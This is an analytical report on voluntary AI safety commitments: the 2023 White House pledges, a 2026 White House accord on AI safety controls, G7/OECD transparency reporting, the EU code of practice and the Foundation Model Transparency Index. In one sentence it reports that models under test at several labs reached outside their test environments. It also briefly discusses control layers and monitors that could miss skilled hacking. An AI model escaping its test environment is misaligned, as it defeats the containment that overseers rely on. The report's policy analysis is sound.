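Scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming. Yet according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, it rushed internal tests of its GPT-4o model through in a week, and a whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The study, by design, did not consider such reports.

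The provenance commitment had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because the rule about silence did not apply to it. Eight companies made no models that generate sound or images, and each automatically received all four points, the same number Apple earned in total. The researchers made no similar allowance on weight security for companies that largely don't develop models. Comparisons between companies in different businesses are therefore rough, and a gap of a few points means little.

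Companies often judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, but the scoring criteria required something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but got no point for it because it didn't specify that the program covered AI systems.

### Did joining raise the scores?

Early signatories scored higher, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. The six Forum members averaged 74.4%, while the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. Either joining made companies more open, or more open companies were more likely to join.

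The companies that signed in July 2023 were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, the same as Palantir and Scale AI. This suggests that signing early was not enough, though one company can't settle the matter.

The Forum could have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports on putting safety commitments into practice. Membership also earned points directly. Seven companies received credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they belonged to the Forum. The indicator for this is worth 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the 33.7-point gap between members and non-members.

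Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off. Both scored 66.7%, well above every non-member. It seems more likely that they were already disclosing more than most companies before they joined, though they may have changed quickly afterwards.

Extra time doesn't explain much either, since the July group had about two months longer than the September group and both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better. The text of the commitments supports this, because the models it named as examples of the frontier all came from companies in the July group.

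Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only after they had signed, so their data can't support a difference-in-differences estimate. Their search also covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so OpenAI could earn a point for a practice it adopted that February, before it made the corresponding promise in July. For Apple, the search covered the year and a half before it signed.

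Researchers could supply much of the missing evidence by applying the same 30 indicators to archived documents from June 2023, and to companies that didn't sign, such as Mistral and xAI. The comparison would be clearest up to May 2024, because Mistral and xAI then signed a different set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Until someone does this, a selection effect is the better explanation for most of the gap, though it doesn't rule out some benefit from signing.

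### The case that the commitments helped

Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the commitments were a good first step. Companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law, and policymakers could see a prototype before deciding what to make compulsory. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, called them a foundation for work with governments around the world. As a signatory, Amazon had an interest in praising them, but later policy did develop along similar lines. In Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to improve how they manage risk, take responsibility for safety and inform outsiders.

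The White House also improved on its 2023 commitments, in which it had asked much the same of companies that train frontier models as of those that mostly use other companies' models. Its 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse gave companies different duties according to the services they run.

MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting. The companies were describing their own work, and some might have done it without the commitments.

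Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that the public didn't know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what they were testing for. The commitments may therefore have encouraged more testing without making the results much more visible.

The 2023 commitments did give critics a definite standard to check companies against. Without them, Wang and colleagues would have had to choose their own standard, and companies could have replied that they had never agreed to it. The researchers recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion, fit each company's role and come with public progress reports, for instance six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each promise, though they don't treat the page as proof of compliance.

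### The Accord of September 2026

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached outside their test environments. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, so the title doesn't limit the Accord to machines that surpass people.

Five chief executives signed: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. In December the White House listed SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. The document consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of its wording on four layers of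 control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
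4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

For example, a developer might block a model's internet access while testing its hacking skills. The internal team would check that this control was switched on and had no gaps, and the auditor would examine it separately. If the auditor found a way through, the board committee would hear about it from someone other than the managers who built the block, and could insist on a repair.

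The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the text creates no new legal requirements, though it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". A company that ignored it would not be fined, but would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

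The text set no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and met the companies on 3 December. They agreed on the following timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out from the White House's statement:

| What each company will do | Date |
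|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Its minimum standards would not be due for another month, so the auditor might have to start work without knowing what the company would count as adequate. Companies need only "aim" to meet the date for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

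### Self-policing and its critics

The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president argued for this approach on the day of the signing. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Supporters can also point to speed, since the companies agreed on dates just over nine weeks after signing.

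A joint agreement could also ease the competitive pressure on developers not to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the leading developers wanted government-backed rules because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. They wanted a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The Accord gives six of these developers common duties and a government forum for discussing those duties. It doesn't provide for government verification, and it doesn't include Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments.

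Several executives presented the Accord as a way to earn trust. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Audits could justify that confidence, but people who never learn the findings would be relying only on the fact that an audit took place.

Newsweek's commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), mocked the idea of relying on morality in corporate boardrooms. The criticism is fair, though companies do sometimes keep promises that no court would enforce. Deutscher (2026) raises a more specific doubt in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noting that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. Leading developers had guardrails before they signed, and those guardrails sometimes failed. If a company merely relabels its existing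 controls as the first layer, the Accord will have changed nothing at that level, and any gain would have to come from the people who check the controls.

Amodei, a signatory, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Basu describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws that leaves tougher regulation possible. Harrison saw the threat of regulation behind many negotiated agreements, but that threat is weak for now because Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

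None of the four layers gives staff a protected way to report that a control has failed. A board committee that hears only from control teams and auditors could miss what an engineer elsewhere in the company knows. Ten days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

### The two texts compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
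|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, in three rounds | 6 |
| Precision | Names many activities, but rarely how much is enough | Names who must check controls, but not how strong the controls must be |
| Deadlines | None | None at signing; five dates agreed in December |
| Outside checking | External red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws | An external auditor of each company's controls |
| What companies must publish | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety evaluations | A roadmap for technical controls |

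The Accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments on simple facts. Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor or formed a committee far more easily than whether it has done enough to "protect children". But the Accord is no more precise about the quality of the controls. The auditor has to judge whether controls operate as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. A monitor designed to catch only the crudest hacking attempts can therefore pass the audit and still miss a skilled one.

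Responsible Care's outside certifiers, who examined management practices, made no discernible difference to average emissions. The Accord's auditors could avoid that result if they attack the controls themselves and are free to call a working control inadequate. Their independence will also matter, because each company hires its own auditor. In 2024, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". The Accord provides for assessments but leaves each company's board to act on them.

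The 2023 commitments promised the public more information about companies' models than the Accord does, and Wang and colleagues could score the companies' disclosure. Under the Accord's four layers, the auditors report to the board, so a company could comply fully and become safer as a result while outsiders learned little beyond the roadmap. Publishing each auditor's name, terms of work and main findings would let outsiders judge the audits without exposing security details.

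Selection effects will also complicate any evaluation of the Accord. Five of its six signatories appear in the study of the 2023 commitments, where their published scores average 71.3%, against 43.9% for the other 11 companies. A researcher who compared the two groups in 2027 would start with a gap of about 27 points that the Accord did not cause. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored 73.3% and 66.7% and did not sign, would make a better comparison group. Researchers would need to score both groups' published safety practices before the December deadlines, and ideally also test their models.

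## The G7 code of conduct and the EU code of practice

The White House gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept its 2023 commitments, and no law backed them. Two other codes are meant to address these weaknesses. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, asks organisations to report publicly on how they follow its 2023 code of conduct. The European Union tied its 2025 code of practice to a law, the AI Act, so regulators can fine companies that fail to meet the duties the code covers.

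### How G7 reporting works

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that year. Its 11 actions include testing systems before release, publishing their limitations and investing in safety research. In 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how organisations applied the code and asked the OECD to find a way to do it. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the final version in February 2025.

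*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is based on the first 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. According to the paper, any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD defines advanced AI so broadly that both OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school have submitted reports.

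Reporting in the first round worked as follows:

1. The organisation chose whether to describe its practices as a whole, particular models or a mixture.
2. It answered 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, publishing information about systems, internal governance, labelling AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society.
3. It confirmed that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge. This is the last item in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.
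4. The OECD published the answers in full under the organisation's name and encouraged it to update them every year.

The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers, so a false answer would appear on its website in the same form as a true one. The OECD also has a brand that recognises organisations for taking part, though it warns that this recognition doesn't certify compliance with the code. Researchers at the University of Tokyo (2025) had recommended letting participants display a logo because few people had heard of the scheme, even inside participating companies. A customer who saw the logo could easily assume that someone had inspected the company and trust it more for no good reason.

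### What companies wrote

OpenAI gave a fairly informative answer about testing in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It wrote that it had worked with "more than 100 external red teamers" before launching its GPT-4o model. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, and they had access to versions of the model for several months. A journalist could check these details with the testers, and a rival could compare them with its own testing.

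OpenAI could also choose which tests to describe in its answer, and it left out its reportedly rushed internal tests of the same model.

Its answer about training data was much less useful. OpenAI wrote that its system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models, contain general information about data sources, which it keeps "at a high level" partly to protect trade secrets. The question was only whether the organisation provides information about its sources, so it was easy for OpenAI to answer without naming any. Bogen and colleagues found the same problem with many other questions. Companies asked about privacy, for example, tended to confirm that they had a policy without explaining how they keep personal details out of training data.

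Anthropic answered most questions in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) by linking to sections of its website. Those sections may be detailed, but Anthropic can change them at any time, so a reader who follows the links in 2027 may not find what they showed in 2025. About a third of the first 24 reports used links extensively. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in their reports, even though they have the staff to give more.

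A direct question can still bring out new information. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, OpenAI earned no point for detecting insider threats. The G7 questionnaire asks whether an organisation has a programme for this, and in April 2025 OpenAI answered that it had a dedicated team and monitored for unusual activity. OpenAI may have set up the team after the study's cut-off date, or it may already have had one. The answer made OpenAI more transparent in either case, but it reflects an improvement in the security of the model weights only if the team was new.

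Most organisations didn't distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They also described their safety tests without giving measures such as error rates. Both omissions limit what anyone can learn from summaries of the reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which covers the first 20 reports, concludes that few organisations had adopted technical tools such as watermarks and that companies selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts.

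### From the code to a system card

Under the code's third action, reproduced in the OECD's *Pilot phase* (2024), developers should report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They should publish a report for "all new significant releases" and include the results of red-teaming.

The OECD turned this into a question about whether the organisation publishes such documents, how often it updates them and what they contain. OpenAI replied by listing its system cards for GPT-4o and other products. The GPT-4o card is the kind of document the code calls for, a public account by OpenAI of the model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests.

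However, OpenAI's rule is narrower than the code's. The company wrote that it "typically" publishes system cards for significant releases that advance the frontier of capabilities or present new risks. A release could be significant without doing either. The day before it filed its report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The OECD doesn't review reports, so outsiders had to notice the difference between the two rules.

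The GPT-4o card isn't good evidence that the code changed OpenAI's behaviour, either. The company's list includes a card for DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, so it was publishing such cards before the G7 had a code.

### Who reported and who stayed away

| Round | Reports published |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026, to the end of November | 35 |

At least 15 organisations reported in both rounds, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta and xAI reported in neither, and no Chinese company appears in either list.

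The growth in 2026 looks less impressive beside the number of pledges. When the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in May, more than 50 organisations had already promised to complete it (OECD, 2026). By the end of November, only about 20 of them had published a report. Amazon, which reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. They may still do so, since the OECD accepts submissions all year, though it had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis. Filing a report is easier than keeping most safety promises, so the gap is a reason to be cautious about counting pledges as results.

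Seventeen organisations had joined a task force that informed the framework's design, but fewer than half of them submitted a report in the first round. Bogen and colleagues suggest one reason is that a company with unusually good practices does little for its reputation by reporting if readers can't compare it with its competitors. The first reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models.

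Small firms often lacked the staff to complete the questionnaire or didn't know enough about the models they had bought.

The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, should make comparison easier. It separates model developers from companies that build or use applications, and it replaces many open questions with checkboxes. It also includes questions about AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some autonomy. The checkboxes don't show how thorough a company was, since it can tick "internal red teaming" whether two employees spent an afternoon on it or fifty spent a month. Companies must still answer some questions in writing. One of these, more promising than anything in the first version, is who has the authority to release a model and what evidence that person must see.

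### Coordination inside companies

Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had unexpectedly clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Disclosure could plausibly improve conduct in this way. For example, a lawyer answering a question about incidents might ask the engineers who keeps the records and discover that each team assumed another was doing it. The company could then fix the problem, even if nobody outside read the report.

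The evidence for this benefit is thin because it consists of participants' own impressions, with no comparison group. Bogen and colleagues recommend encouraging companies to explain how their processes have changed, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. A specific account, such as a new rule for escalating incidents, would be more convincing than a general statement that communication has improved.

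Participants also objected strongly to ranking the reports, which they thought would penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. This is a fair objection to a ranking that counts admitted problems, because companies that hid their failures would rank highest. A ranking based on how specific and checkable the answers are would have the opposite effect, and would give careful companies the recognition they now struggle to get.

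### How the EU wrote its code and who signed

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act lets them use an approved code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, correspond to duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. The safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm.

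Independent chairs led the drafting of the EU code, working with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports nearly 1,000 participants. The drafters missed their May 2025 target, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the legal duties began. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology businesses were meanwhile pressing the Commission to delay enforcing the AI Act, which it refused to do at the time.

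Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

### What signing does for a company

The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code of practice, but signing changes how they show that they comply. Mistral, which signed, can follow the measures in the code, and the Commission will concentrate on whether it does so. Meta, which didn't sign, has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, with less certainty about what the Commission will accept. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to do the same as Meta on transparency and copyright.

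The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* promises signatories more predictability and less paperwork. Lower legal costs would give even a company that dislikes the code reason enough to sign it, which makes a signature weaker evidence of a company's commitment to safety.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about their risk assessments, according to the European Commission.

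Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers that the Commission has had since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also impose a fine of up to

max(€15 million, 3% of worldwide annual turnover).

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The fixed sum is the higher figure for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

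Hill reports that the rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began. The EU has also postponed some other parts of the Act. For example, its rules on high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### Are signatories complying?

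The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. The Commission is better placed than anyone else to know, but it also promoted the code, and outsiders can't tell from such a general statement what each company has done.

The code requires signatories to report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, looked for companies' arrangements for such reports. It found no information about a serious incident framework at Anthropic, although the company regularly published reports on misuse of its models. Independent researchers mostly have to work from published documents, so, as with the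 White House scores, a lack of public evidence doesn't prove a breach.

The code has probably influenced at least one public document. In May 2026, about two months before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety and security practices align with the EU code and other emerging requirements. But California already required large developers to publish a safety framework, so OpenAI's document can't be attributed to the EU code alone. Explaining how existing practices fit a rule also takes less effort than changing them.

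Companies' G7 reports are another clue to EU law's influence. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that organisations in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their approach to AI governance. The organisations had some reason to flatter regulators, but they could have named many other influences, and EU law carried the prospect of fines.

Researchers could learn more from the companies that didn't fully sign. Meta and the signatories face the same legal duties, so a difference in how their practices change after July 2025 would be some evidence of the code's own effect. But the comparison group is a single large company, so Meta's own strategy could explain almost any result. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so researchers could compare its safety practices with its transparency and copyright practices. This comparison could also suffer from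 a selection effect, since xAI may have chosen the chapter that required the fewest changes.

### Did companies write their own rules?

A common objection to such codes is that the companies they cover help write them and will favour rules they already follow. The G7 scheme is more open to this objection. The OECD acknowledges that leading AI developers informed the reporting framework, and IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft contributed to the task force that developed the second version. Participants opposed a ranking, and the OECD's account of the first round recommends treating reports as good-faith contributions.

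Defenders of the EU code point to how it was drafted. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes Juha Heikkilä, the Commission's adviser on AI, stressing that independent chairs led the work and more than 1,000 stakeholders took part. Drafters also need companies' help, because outsiders know too little about how developers train and test their models to write workable rules alone.

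The number of participants is weak evidence that companies didn't dominate the drafting of the EU code, because a thousand people can comment on a draft while a few companies with large legal teams and exclusive technical knowledge have most of the influence. The code's legal basis offers better protection, since companies could press for lenient measures but couldn't use the code to remove the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the drafters didn't give every company what it wanted. The G7 scheme has no underlying law, so companies have no obligation to report anything its designers leave out of the questionnaire.

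### The two codes compared

| | G7 code of conduct | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Organisations confirm their own answers; the OECD doesn't verify them | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Penalties | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Use by outsiders | Anyone can read the full reports, though they are hard to compare | Regulators can see much more than the public |

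The EU code is much stronger on checking and penalties. A company that overstated its safety testing in a G7 report would probably face only criticism, if anyone noticed. If it did so in documents for the AI Office, officials could test the model themselves and order changes. How much this matters will depend on how often the AI Office uses these powers, which it has had for only four months.

The advantage is less clear for people outside government. Under the EU code's transparency chapter, signatories keep detailed documentation on each model and give it to the AI Office on request, but the code only encourages them to consider making it public. A hospital choosing between two models might therefore learn more from the companies' G7 reports, even though nobody has checked them.

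The two schemes could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The new G7 questionnaire includes a box for organisations that use the EU code. The AI Office could compare what a company tells the public in its G7 report with what it tells regulators in private, and ask for a correction where they differ.

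## Company disclosure as measured by the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses. The index has had three editions and covers both signatories and non-signatories. It therefore gives a better view of whether companies disclose more as the number of codes grows than the White House study, which scored only signatories, and only once.

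### How a company earns a point

The index has 100 indicators, each a question worth one point. In the latest edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. Each company answers the questions for one flagship model.

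As in the White House study, two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 their first scores matched 89.4% of the time, compared with 75.6% in that study, which suggests the index's questions are clearer. Companies then see their draft scores and can contest them or disclose more. In 2025 each company clarified or updated its answers to an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

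The first indicator in the 2025 edition covers how the developer acquires the data used to build its model. To earn the point, a company must make clear which of these methods it uses: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from its own products, licensed data, new data made by people, model-generated data, or something else.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes companies' answers with their scores. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM says it gets data by acquiring public datasets, crawling the web, licensing data and generating data with models, and it received the point for this answer. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI says it trained its o3 model on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI scored zero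 because the researchers found the exact methods unclear. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI crawled the public material itself or took datasets that others had compiled, or whether it used models to generate data.

OpenAI's zero is defensible, but the company gave a substantive answer that a more lenient scorer might have accepted. IBM also knew better what the scorers wanted. The researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and Wan and colleagues observe that almost every IBM answer follows the sample's format.

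### The rise in 2024

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Who gathered the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Developers for 7, researchers for 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

The exact average score for 2025 is 40.69, which Wan and colleagues also give as 40. A journal published their paper on the 2025 edition in 2026, but no newer edition of the index had appeared by early December of that year.

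For the first edition of the index, the researchers searched the internet for information companies had already published. For the second, they asked 19 developers to submit reports covering all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that these reports contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per developer.

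AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, raised its score from 25 points to 75 on the same questions by disclosing much more about the same model, Jurassic-2. The researchers also scored OpenAI on one model both times, and it gained one point.

Some of the rise probably came from better measurement, since researchers searching the internet could have missed public documents that a company's own staff would know about. The new information also varied in value. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training, while others only clarified that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

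Still, this is fairly good evidence that cooperation between academics and companies can increase transparency. Companies published the new information in reports written for the index, so these disclosures are easier to attribute to the index than a general improvement would be. The researchers also spent weeks discussing the answers with staff, who could use the questions to press for disclosure inside their companies.

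Public scoring can improve products as well. Bommasani and colleagues point to an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini found that all three had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had gaps as large as those it had found. Unlike these audits, which tested how well products worked, the 2024 index recorded only what companies disclosed about their products.

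### Why the gain did not last

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23), according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell to businesses.

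Companies faced few consequences for refusing to take part in the index. Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score. The researchers scored six companies that had not provided their own reports, including Anthropic and xAI, because they considered these companies too important to leave out.

Disclosure about a model also goes out of date when the company replaces that model. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind Jurassic-2. By 2025 its flagship was Jamba, and it gave none of these figures. Companies decide what to disclose with each new model, and by 2025 the reasons for secrecy had grown. Wan and colleagues mention copyright lawsuits, which discourage developers from describing their training data, and heavy investment in computing, which companies may regard as a competitive advantage.

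Some companies now explain why they withhold information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic stated that the information is proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

Most of the drop in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from changes in which companies were scored. The nine companies that appear in both editions fell by about 6 points on average, from 55.3 to 49.2. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

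None of those four wrote its own report, which probably lowered their scores. Companies that wrote reports in 2025 averaged 54, while the others averaged 25. To see how much the reports mattered, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as a model's weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of the six points, and the others earned 3.5. This gap is narrower, but it suggests that the companies that declined to write reports are also more secretive in general.

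Of the nine companies in both editions, Anthropic and Mistral had stopped writing their own reports. The average score of the other seven fell only from 56.0 to 54.1, but some companies' scores changed much more. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in any edition, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31.

Only six companies appear in all three editions:

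| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, so the pattern doesn't depend on which companies joined or left the index. On average, the six kept about 7 of the 18 points they had gained, almost entirely because of AI21 Labs and Amazon.

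The revised questions make even this comparison uncertain. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for roughly describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier. Developers now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and they can earn some points by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Scoring the 2025 answers against the original questions would show how much the revision changed the scores.

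The companies' rankings are safer to compare across years than their total scores, because every company faced the same questions in a given year. Among the six companies scored in both 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to second to last. A harder test alone would not reverse the order, but a test on different subjects could.

The nine unchanged indicators allow the cleanest comparison. Wan and colleagues give examples from these rather than a total, and several show companies clearly disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips used to train Llama 2, but only the type for Llama 4. It also published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and its score fell in all three parts of the index.

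Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. Its 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and its 2025 score was for Medium 3, whose weights it kept private. Mistral also refused to take part in 2025, so the researchers had to find its information themselves. Its points for what goes into its model fell from 15 to zero. The change of model and the refusal to take part both contributed to the overall fall, but the score doesn't show how much each mattered.

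### Choice and commercial pressure

Wan and colleagues argue that scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's full score shows that lawsuits and competition do not make such disclosure impossible.

That argument is convincing against companies that claim they can't disclose more, but disclosing more is easier for some than for others. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 68 points, while the seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing, but few people using a chatbot at home would choose one based on that information.

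IBM may also have less to protect, since it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which is small for this industry. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it. In the 2025 edition, no frontier developer scored higher than Anthropic, which scored 46.

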